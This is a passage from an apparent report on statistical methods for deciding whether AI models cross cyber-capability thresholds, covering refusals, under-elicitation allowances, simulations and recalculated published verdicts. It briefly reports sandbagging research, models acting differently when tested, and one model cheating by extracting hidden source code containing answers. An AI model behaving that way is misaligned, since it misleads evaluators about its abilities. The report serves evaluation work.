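| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |

The counts of successes and other failures, and the scores without refusals, are this report's own calculations. Before verification, Sol succeeded in every attempt it did not refuse. Leaving out refusals gives all three models higher scores than they got in the later test, possibly because they refused the harder challenges more often. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the later runs also differed in date and perhaps in how OpenAI was running the models, so verification may not explain the whole change in scores, which for Luna was a drop.

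Treating refusals as missing evidence is safer. The score then becomes a range, from counting every refusal as a failure to counting every refusal as a success. For Sol before verification, that range is 9.4% to 100%, which is too wide for any useful verdict. Suppose five of the eleven failures at lateral movement in the running example were refusals. The phase score would be 0.45 if they counted as failures, 0.60 if the evaluator left them out and 0.70 if they counted as successes. The verdict under the minimum rule would be undetermined until the evaluator tested a version of the model that did not refuse.

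The October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) has the same gap. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack requests where the firm lacked privileged access or the provider did not offer it. Booz Allen notes that models which refuse to attack may still help find vulnerabilities. The index averages a model's vulnerability and attack scores. A hypothetical model with a vulnerability score of 40 would have an index of 20 if the evaluator entered zero for attacks, and 63 if the model could match the highest attack score so far, 86. With a cut-off of 60, the refusals alone would not settle whether the model crossed it. Refusals show what a customer with ordinary access can obtain, which matters for deciding on safeguards, but they are poor evidence about a threshold that describes what the model can do.

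When a safeguard outside the model blocks a prompt, it has the same effect as a refusal. This happened in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with the protections for ordinary customers. Evaluators can usually see refusals and blocked prompts in the test record. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to spot because the model appears to try and fail.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests. The monitor found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI has also confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, and its monitor may miss underperformance that leaves no trace in a model's written reasoning. The search therefore gives some reassurance about models up to late 2025,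 but evaluators cannot use it to work out how large an allowance to make for newer ones.

### Multiplying the odds

An evaluator who suspects under-elicitation needs a way to calculate how much of it would change the verdict. Adding a fixed number of points to every score is a poor method, because adding 0.15 to reconnaissance would take it from 0.90 to 1.05. Multiplying the odds of success avoids this. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 0.45 has odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. An odds factor f turns a phase score s into

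s′ = f × s / (1 − s + f × s)

which always stays between 0 and 1. Using it as an allowance for under-elicitation is this report's own proposal and not an established standard. The table doubles the odds in every phase of the running example.

| Phase | Score | Odds | Score with the odds doubled (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.95 |
| Initial access | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
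| Privilege escalation | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Lateral movement | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Final objective | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.82 |

All five phases now score above 0.60, so the verdict under the minimum rule changes to "crossed". The plain average rises from 0.68 to 0.80, which does not change its verdict. The product of the scores more than doubles, from 0.13 to 0.31, because the improvements in the five phases multiply.

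The break-even value for a single phase is the odds at the cut-off c divided by the odds at the measured score:

f = [c / (1 − c)] / [s / (1 − s)]

For lateral movement, the required factor is 1.50/0.82, or 1.83. No other phase scores below 0.60, so 1.83 is also the break-even value for the minimum rule. The required factor rises steeply as scores fall.

| Measured phase score | Odds factor needed to reach 0.60 (own calculation) |
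|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 |
| 0.10 | 13.5 |
| 0.05 | 28.5 |

The break-even factor differs between rules. The weighted mean that puts half the weight on lateral movement gives 0.59, so the verdict is "not crossed". Multiplying the score in every phase by only 1.03 would bring this mean to the cut-off (own calculation), so the verdict would be reversed if the tests understated capability by almost any amount.

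### Choosing a plausible range

Published comparisons give some idea of how large an odds factor can be.

| Source | What changed | Score before | Score after | Odds factor (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Spending limit, GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 1.5 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Spending limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 2.0 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Spending limit, Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 2.3 |
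| Wei and colleagues | Retries and better instructions | 58% | Over 81% | Over 3.1 |
| Petrov and Volkov | Agent software for a memory-corruption test, 2024 | 24% | 76% | 10 |
| Petrov and Volkov | Five weeks of work on an agent for InterCode-CTF, 2024 | 40% | 92% | 17 |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | Access for attack-testing teams instead of defenders | 8% | 68% | 24 |

The first three factors are much closer together than the gains in percentage points, which were 2.6, 10.3 and 18.8. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve in points, but the higher limit still cut its failures by almost a third. This supports describing such effects as odds factors, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

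The table is not a random sample of tests, because researchers are more likely to publish a large improvement than a failed attempt to find one. The two 2024 rows also compare early, simple agents with much better ones. An evaluator who has used a large budget and good software should expect a smaller factor, but one who has tested with a small budget and a basic agent has little reason to assume a factor below 2. The break-even value for the running example, 1.83, is within the range that Kassianik and colleagues found by raising only the spending limit, from $0.80 to $2.10.

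The best evidence comes from improving the test. Suppose that five times as many tokens raise the score for lateral movement from 0.45 to 0.55. This multiplies the odds by 1.49, and multiplying them by a further 1.23 would reach the cut-off. The evaluator can then ask whether better tools could plausibly provide that further increase. Wei and colleagues advise raising the number of tries and the length of each attempt until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. After that, the upper end of the range needs to cover only what remains untested.

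A cheaper stopping point is the budget at which each success costs least. AISI reports Irregular's proposal to calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success first falls as larger budgets allow more successes, then rises as failing runs use more tokens. Beyond the lowest point, extra spending is less efficient, but a well-funded attacker may accept the higher cost, so that point does not mark the limit of the model's ability.

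Extrapolating scores from smaller token budgets is risky. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a change it says could cross capability thresholds. This multiplies the odds of success by about 8. If each further doubling of the budget added the same number of points, the model would reach 60% at about 2.4 billion tokens (own calculation), but the gains may shrink before then. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined.

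Evaluators also shouldn't multiply the factors for budget, tools and retries without checking that they are independent. In AISI's tests, better software reached the same success rate with about an eighth of the tokens. A larger budget could therefore have provided some of the same gain as better software, and multiplying the two factors would count that gain twice.

The range depends on who could use the model and how. Anterola and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove its safeguards. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, an evaluator might leave further training out of the range, unless the threshold is meant to cover theft of the model.

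### Why one factor may not fit every phase

If the tries are independent, a second try multiplies the odds of success by 11 in the reconnaissance phase but by 2.8 in the lateral movement phase (own calculation). A second try does not improve the odds if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

The attacker also has to be able to start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. An attacker can study a copy of a program offline repeatedly, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Lateral movement takes place inside a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. An evaluator might therefore allow a large factor for work on copied files and almost none for retries at lateral movement.

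Token limits can have the opposite effect. If lateral movement takes longer than the other phases, a fixed budget will cut off more of its attempts, and a larger budget will raise its score the most. Unsuitable tools may mainly affect the phases that involve other machines. The evaluator can allow for these differences with a separate range for each phase. Under the minimum rule in the running example, only the factor for lateral movement matters. With a factor of 1.2 for lateral movement and 3 for the other four phases, the lowest score would be 0.50 and the verdict would still be "not crossed".

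An odds factor cannot correct a score of zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. When a phase has no successes, the evaluator should change the conditions and test again, or start from the upper end of the confidence interval.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate ability, for example when the answers were in the model's training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that some agents train on published solutions from hacking competitions and are then tested on challenges from overlapping events. Their higher scores may reflect familiarity with the format rather than skill that transfers to new tasks.

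Kassianik and colleagues checked whether models remembered answers from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which defenders investigate attacks. They gave models the questions without tools or access to the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points and GPT-5.5 54.9%, while Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore be wrong here too.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks outside cybersecurity. It counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

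METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
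| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may be too strict, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

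The same choice can affect a phase score. If three of the nine successes at lateral movement were shortcuts, the score would be 0.45 with them counted as successes, 0.35 with them left out and 0.30 with them counted as failures. To reach the cut-off, the odds of success would have to be multiplied by 1.8, 2.8 or 3.5, respectively (own calculation). An evaluator should therefore correct for cheating before allowing for under-elicitation.

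If the scores may still reflect cheating or remembered answers, the range of odds factors should extend below 1. The plain average's verdict, "crossed" at 0.68, could then also flip. Cutting the odds by a third in every phase would lower the average to just under 0.60 (own calculation).

### Can an allowance justify any verdict?

A sceptic could object that an evaluator free to choose any odds factor can declare almost any threshold crossed. Every score above zero reaches 0.60 with a large enough factor, and nobody can prove that a better test would not have revealed more capability. A developer could exploit the same freedom by choosing a factor of 1 and describing the measured score as the model's full ability.

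The objection is a good reason not to report only a verdict that already includes an allowance. It is a weaker reason to make no allowance, because that assumes a factor of 1, which the comparisons above show is often wrong. The evaluator can report the measured scores and the break-even value, the factor at which the verdict changes, which does not depend on anyone's preferred allowance. In the running example, the verdict under the minimum rule changes if the tests missed enough ability at lateral movement to multiply the odds by 1.83. Readers could compare that figure with the measured effects of larger budgets or better tools.

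Break-even values also help decide who should carry the burden of proof. A phase score of 0.05 would need a factor of 28.5, which is larger than any in the table of published comparisons, so anyone who claims that the phase is capable should provide strong evidence. A score of 0.55 would need a factor of only 1.2, so the burden should fall on anyone who claims that the threshold has not been crossed.

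This does not settle whether 1.83 is plausible for a particular model. Two evaluators can agree on the break-even value and still disagree about the verdict, especially if they suspect deliberate underperformance, for which there is no measured factor. But they can now test what they disagree about. A developer who thinks 1.83 is too large an allowance can rerun the lateral movement tests with more tokens and better tools, and publish how far the score rises.

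## Combining the uncertainties and stating a verdict

Until someone reruns the lateral movement tests, the evaluator in the running example has to reach a verdict without knowing how much luck and under-elicitation affected the scores. With slightly better tools and slightly better luck, the model might reach 12 successes in 20 attempts, even if neither alone would be enough. A simulation can vary luck and elicitation together and count how often each rule gives each verdict.

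### The simulation, step by step

1. Before testing, the evaluator lists the aggregation rules that the threshold's wording allows, with a comparable cut-off for each and any weights.
2. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for the odds factor, the number that represents capability the test missed.
3. In each repetition, the computer draws one odds factor from this range and uses it to adjust all five phase scores.
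4. It draws a new number of successes for each phase, using the adjusted score as the chance of success and the same number of attempts as the real test.
5. It applies every rule to these results and records one verdict per rule.
6. After 10,000 repetitions, the evaluator counts the "crossed" verdicts separately for each rule.

The table shows the results for the running example, first with fixed odds factors and then with a factor drawn from a range. The weighted mean assigns a weight of 0.40 to lateral movement and 0.15 to each of the other phases.

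| Odds factor | Plain mean reads "crossed" | Weighted mean reads "crossed" | Minimum reads "crossed" (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance) | 97% | 67% | 7% |
| 1.5 | Over 99% | 98% | 35% |
| 2 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 64% |
| 3 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% |
| Drawn from 1 to 3 | Over 99% | 95% | 49% |

In the last row, the factor ranges from 1 to 3 and equal ratios have equal chances, so it is as likely to fall between 1 and 1.73 as between 1.73 and 3. The range is illustrative, but its upper end is close to the factor of 3.1 that Wei and colleagues obtained from retries and better instructions.

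The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Adjusting the scores first represents a rerun of the test with better tools. If the computer drew the successes first and adjusted them afterwards, a factor of 2 would give 55% for the minimum instead of 64%.

Averaging the last row into a single figure would make the result depend on which rules the evaluator included. The average is 81% with all the rules and 74% without the weighted mean, and adding another lenient rule would raise it. It also rests on an unstated value judgement, because weighting the rules equally amounts to a view about what the threshold means. In the last row, the plain mean and the minimum give different verdicts in 51% of repetitions, and more testing cannot show which is the right interpretation of the threshold.

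### Which input drives the result

The evaluator can hold one uncertainty fixed and vary the other to find out how much each contributes. These are the results under the minimum rule.

| What varies | Repetitions that read "crossed" (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Sampling error only | 7% |
| Odds factor only, from 1 to 3 | 45% |
| Both | 49% |
| Both, with 200 attempts per phase instead of 20 | 46% |
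| Both, with the odds factor limited to 1 to 1.5 | 19% |

Most of the uncertainty in the verdict comes from under-elicitation. Ten times as many attempts would leave the verdict almost as uncertain as before, but evidence that the tests missed only a little capability would lower the share from 49% to 19%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on better tools and larger token limits for this model before paying for more repeats.

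The evaluator can trace the result to individual phases in the same way. Doubling the odds only at lateral movement raises the share of "crossed" verdicts from 7% to 34%. Doubling them only in the other four phases raises it to 12%, and doubling them in all five raises it to 64%. If the scores were exact, only the factor for lateral movement would matter, but sampling error makes the factor for privilege escalation matter too, because without an allowance that phase's score would fall below the cut-off in 40% of repeats.

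### Safety margins and a third verdict

Engineers and regulators have long had to decide whether an uncertain measurement meets a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out several ways to do this. Under "simple acceptance", the inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. When the measured value is very close to the limit, this decision has up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

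A guard band is a safety margin between the legal limit and the value at which the inspector acts. In one of the guide's examples, police enforce a limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they need a reading of at least about 107 km/h, so they issue no tickets below that. A guard band can also protect the buyer. One international standard for manufactured parts moves the acceptance limit inwards by two standard uncertainties, so the chance of accepting a faulty part is at most 2.3%.

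An evaluator who puts a margin on both sides of the cut-off creates a third verdict, "undetermined", for scores within the margin. If the margin is two standard errors on each side of 0.60, the plain mean must be at least about 0.69 for "crossed" and at most about 0.51 for "not crossed" (own calculation). The running example's score of 0.68 is therefore undetermined, but one more success would change the verdict to "crossed".

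OIML assumes that the inspector has corrected for every known and significant systematic effect and that the requirement concerns a single quantity. Cyber tests often meet neither condition, because under-elicitation is a systematic effect of unknown size and five phase scores become a single quantity only after someone chooses an aggregation rule. A margin based on the standard error alone would therefore be too narrow.

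The simulation shows how often a repeated test would give the result "crossed", but a verdict should depend on how likely it is that the model really meets the cut-off. To estimate this, the evaluator can repeatedly draw a possible true success rate for each phase instead of a new test result, apply the odds factor and check each rule. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test, the true rate after k successes in n attempts follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The next table gives the results, with "crossed" for a probability of at least 95% and "not crossed" for one of at most 5%.

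| Rule | Odds factor | Probability that the true rates meet the cut-off (own calculation) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 93% | Undetermined |
| Plain mean | Drawn from 1 to 3 | 99% | Crossed |
| Minimum | 1 | 3% | Not crossed |
| Minimum | Drawn from 1 to 3 | 42% | Undetermined |

The 3% depends on treating the phases as unrelated. Lateral movement alone has an 8% chance of a true rate of at least 0.60, and the probability falls to 3% because the other four phases must also reach that rate. If the same general ability drives all five, the probability could be as high as 8%, and the verdict under the minimum would then be undetermined even without an allowance.

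Treating related observations as independent can also produce definite verdicts that the data do not support. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether a car's object detector that meets an error limit in one condition, such as clear weather, also meets it in another, such as rain. The result is undetermined if the data cannot show whether the detector meets the limit. When Patel and Jung counted every sensor frame as a separate observation, the detector failed the limit in several conditions, including rain. But frames from the same drive resemble each other. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one observation instead, those failures became undetermined, and neither of their two datasets had enough recordings to show that any limit was met. An evaluator who counts 20 attempts at one network as 20 independent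 attempts could make the same mistake.

### What a mistake costs

The 5% and 95% limits are conventions. An evaluator who can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes can calculate the probability at which safeguards become worthwhile. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the loss if it has and the developer applies no safeguards, and F the cost of applying safeguards to a model that has not. Going without safeguards has an expected cost of P × M, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Safeguards are worthwhile when

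P × M ≥ (1 − P) × F, or P ≥ F / (F + M)

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving a production process, and notes that guard bands can be seen as approximations to it. Each margin therefore implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The 2.3% limit for faulty parts makes sense if accepting a bad part is a little over 40 times as costly as rejecting a good one. The 99.9% threshold for speeding tickets implies that fining an innocent driver is about 1,000 times as bad as letting a speeding one go (own calculations).

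Suppose that a false alarm would cost a developer $20 million in delays and lost business, and a missed crossing would cause $180 million in harm that safeguards would have prevented. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is at least 20/200, or 10%. Under the minimum rule, the probability in the running example is 3% without an allowance for under-elicitation and 42% with one, so safeguards are worthwhile only if the allowance is included.

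The calculation can also start from the probability and give the ratio of losses at which safeguards become worthwhile. At a probability of 42%, they are worthwhile if the loss from a missed crossing is at least 1.4 times the loss from a false alarm. At 3%, it would have to be at least 33 times as large (own calculation). Readers who disagree about the exact losses may still agree on whether the ratio is above or below these values. Those who think the loss from a missed crossing is 100 times as large should want safeguards at 3%, even though the verdict at that probability is "not crossed", because the decision about safeguards depends on the losses as well as on the model.

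*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probability forecasts, finds that each rule suits some situations, and that using the wrong one adds a loss only where the two rules lead to different actions. The same reasoning applies to rules for aggregating phase scores. With the allowance, the minimum gives 42% and the plain mean 99%. Both exceed the 10% action level, so the developer can add safeguards without settling which rule is right. Without the allowance, the minimum gives 3% and the mean 93%, so the action depends on the choice of rule.

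M should include only harm that the safeguards would prevent. Google similarly argues in its framework that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. That argument lowers M but not P, so it can justify lighter safeguards without changing the verdict on capability.

### Estimating the loss

M is usually harder to estimate than P. Researchers led by SaferAI have tried to model such losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt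 succeeds and the damage per success.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack, each estimated on the condition that the previous step succeeded. This applies the product rule without assuming that the steps are independent. Where an attacker can try several techniques, the model calculates the chance that at least one works. Two independent techniques that each work half the time therefore give 75%, whereas taking the higher of the two probabilities would give 50%.

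Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these quantities for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each quantity and several levels of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model prompted to simulate five different experts.

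The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each of the experts' answers and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values. Each repetition picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Keeping one expert's answers together preserves the links between them. The final distribution pools all the experts. Pooling experts is easier to defend than pooling aggregation rules, because the experts are estimating the same quantity, while the rules give the threshold different meanings.

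The result is a distribution of expected yearly damage in dollars, which would suit a threshold defined by harm. Murray and colleagues give the example of 90% confidence that damage will exceed $1 billion a year once a model passes a certain test score. An evaluator could compare such a figure with Google's cyber threshold if Google specified how many dollars count as severe harm. The figure would be much less useful for OpenAI's capability-based thresholds, because expected damage can rise when more people attack or ransoms grow, even if the model has no new capabilities.

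The simulation also leaves out the sampling error that matters most for a capability verdict, which is the error in the AI model's test scores. It includes the experts' uncertainty about what a given test result means, but the published results fix the AI model's capability at set levels. Murray and colleagues note that users could enter a range of capabilities instead. An evaluator could therefore feed the uncertain test scores into the damage model, so that the final damage estimate reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

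The choice of experts has a large effect. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten. In two other scenarios, the model predicted less damage with the AI of late 2025 than with none, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. This lowered the average, so a change in the shape of the uncertainty can look like a change in risk.

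The four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total damage, so better estimates of attack success alone would not settle M. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, and they probably understate rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The ratios in the previous section can be less precise, because it may be enough to know whether a missed crossing is more or less than 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

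### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers also have rules for acting before a verdict is certain, but do not state these rules as probabilities. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which trigger its full safeguards. Google can base an alert threshold on test results and expert opinion. The alert is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level, which Google calls a safety buffer, therefore covers growth in capability between tests. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

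A model that reaches an alert threshold has not crossed the critical one. Google then assesses how close the model is and writes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead update the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was badly placed. But moving a threshold after a model has reached it carries the same danger as choosing an aggregation rule after seeing the scores, so the reasons for moving it should not depend on a wish to release that model.

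In April 2026 Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but less severe than at the critical levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that an alert threshold is an early warning, while a tracked level is itself a capability threshold. Google has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for cyberattacks. A model between the cyber alert threshold and the critical level is therefore handled according to the response plan.

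A model reaches the tracked level for evading oversight if, given its abilities and without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. An evaluator who remains unsure should therefore conclude that the model has reached the level. The GovAI reviewer welcomes tracked levels in general but calls this wording vague, because it is unclear which tests would decide the matter.

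OpenAI used the same phrase differently for Astra. Its Critical threshold does not mention doubt, and OpenAI used the phrase to describe its own uncertainty after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The phrase served as a provisional third verdict that triggered many of the same precautions as "crossed" while testing continued. Besides pausing some of the work on Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent, including during training and testing. It reached a firm verdict 25 days later.

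Neither company says how unlikely a crossing must be before it counts as ruled out. Taken literally, a crossing could never be ruled out for any model, because no finite test brings the probability to zero. In the running example, the minimum rule without an allowance gives a 3% probability of a crossing. An evaluator who rules out anything below 5% could rule out this crossing, but one who requires less than 1% could not, even though both would report the same scores and probability.

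### The cost of permanent precaution

A developer that treats every undetermined verdict as "crossed" will miss few real crossings, but it may never be able to lift the safeguards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing it takes to clear a model when deploying an unsafe one is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, clearing it takes a clean result on at least 915 tests if the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100. It takes 9,204 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Running 915 tests is well within current practice, but running 92,097 is not, so safeguards against harms that rare would in effect be permanent.

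Under-elicitation makes this worse. If the evaluator considered any under-elicitation factor from 1 to 3 plausible and the scores in the running example stayed the same, even unlimited attempts would leave about a 45% chance that the minimum meets the cut-off. Only a better test or a good reason to narrow that range could end the uncertainty.

Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $2 million a month. If the model has a 58% chance of being below the threshold, a year of safeguards wastes $13.9 million on average. A $3 million study that settled the question within a month would cut this to $4.2 million, including the study itself (own calculation). A developer should be willing to spend more on such a study the longer it expects to remain unsure without one.

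Restricting capable models can also hurt defenders. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help them find and fix flaws before attackers do. Google recommends a moderate level of security for models at its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence may limit the damage if someone steals one. It thinks the benefits of stricter security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

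False alarms arguably matter less when models improve quickly. If the next model will cross the threshold in six months anyway, the developer will soon need the safeguards it builds now, and the false alarm adds only six months of restrictions. The argument holds for a developer's strongest models, but it is weaker for small, cheap models that may stay below the threshold for years. A standing "cannot rule out" verdict would restrict those models with no evidence beyond the limits of the test.

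By stating in advance what would end a precaution, a developer can keep it from becoming permanent by default. In the running example, that could be a rerun of the lateral movement tests under better conditions, followed by a new verdict on a fixed date. If the score stayed near 0.45, the evaluator would have grounds to narrow the range of odds factors. If it rose to 0.60, privilege escalation would matter as much as lateral movement, because both phases would be exactly on the cut-off.

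## Two published verdicts recalculated

The running example gives every count, a rule and a cut-off. Developers publish less about real models, but two official verdicts come with enough numbers to recalculate in part. In November 2025 Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its cyber threshold, and in September 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The recalculations below use the running example's cut-off of 0.60, which neither company applies.

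### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 of 12 and 0 of 13

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges that it had developed with an outside partner, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The first set has 50 challenges, each testing a single task that tends to slow attackers down, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. They cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google focused on the 12 hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six.

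Google expected this set to become too easy for models, so it and its partner also wrote a harder set of 13 challenges. These simulate complete multi-stage attacks and together cover all seven attack types in Rodriguez and colleagues' framework. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google described these results as preliminary.

The model crossed the alert threshold, Google's early warning, on the first set. Google then concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and cited the second set as confirmation. Cybersecurity experts made that decision after reviewing the results, so it did not follow automatically from a score. Outside testers also reported to Google that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

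| How the results are combined | Calculation | Result (own calculation) | At a cut-off of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill set only | 11/12 | 0.92 | Crossed |
| Single-skill set, two shortcut solutions counted as failures | 9/12 | 0.75 | Crossed |
| Mean of the two success rates | (0.92 + 0)/2 | 0.46 | Not crossed |
| All 25 challenges pooled | 11/25 | 0.44 | Not crossed |
| Minimum of the two success rates | 0/13 | 0 | Not crossed |

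Every rule in the table that uses both sets gives "not crossed". A weighted mean would reach 0.60 only if the single-skill set had more than about 65% of the weight. The mean and the pooled score differ slightly because pooling gives each challenge the same weight and the second set has one more challenge. They would give different verdicts only if the cut-off lay between 0.44 and 0.46.

Pooling is more fragile than these figures suggest, because the result depends on which challenges go into the pool. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro also solved all 38 of the easier challenges in the first set. Pooling all 63 challenges would then give 0.78, and the verdict would flip even though the model had shown no new ability to carry out whole attacks.

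In two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut to the answer. These shortcuts affect the alert threshold more than the critical level. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both as intended. To be cautious, they counted both as solved. Counting them as failures lowers the mean of the two rates to 0.38 and the pooled score to 0.36, but changes neither verdict at 0.60.

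It is harder to tell whether nine solutions would still have met the alert threshold, because Google's text gives no number for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and the 2.5 models solved only six of the hard challenges, so nine would probably have been enough under that version. Google has since revised its framework and may have changed the threshold.

### What none out of 13 can show

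The second set is much harder for this model than the first. If both were equally hard, a split as lopsided as 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 in that direction would occur by chance about three times in a million (own calculation).

Thirteen failures still leave room for some ability. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 13 failures in a row would occur 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

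This bound applies to all the challenges that Google and its partner might have written to the same specification, with the model using the same tools and number of attempts. On these data, the model might be able to solve up to about a fifth of them. The calculation treats the 13 challenges as a random sample, although Google chose them to cover seven types of attack. The bound doesn't apply to real company networks, which may be easier or harder than the simulated ones.

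The result for the 13 challenges themselves is more precise. Google made 75 attempts at each challenge with Gemini 3 Pro. If it did the same for the new set, the model failed all 975 attempts, so its average success rate per attempt on those challenges is below about 0.3% at the same confidence. A model with a 0.1% success rate would still fail every attempt 38% of the time (own calculations).

Google's count also leaves out partial progress, which AISI reports for The Last Ones as the average number of steps completed. A similar figure for Google's test would show how close Gemini 3 Pro came.

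### One success is enough

Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The number of attempts has ranged from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the challenge. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of solving the challenge in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of a solve at 1% per attempt (own calculation) |
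|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, hard challenges | 50 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% |

The same ability can therefore look like almost no success or almost complete success. Google gave newer models more attempts so that it could detect rare successes on hard tasks. This suits a threshold about what a model can do, but it makes models harder to compare. Gemini 3 Pro, however, had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra retries do not explain why it solved more challenges. Longer attempts and better tools may explain part of the gain, and Google warns that the comparison is not like for like.

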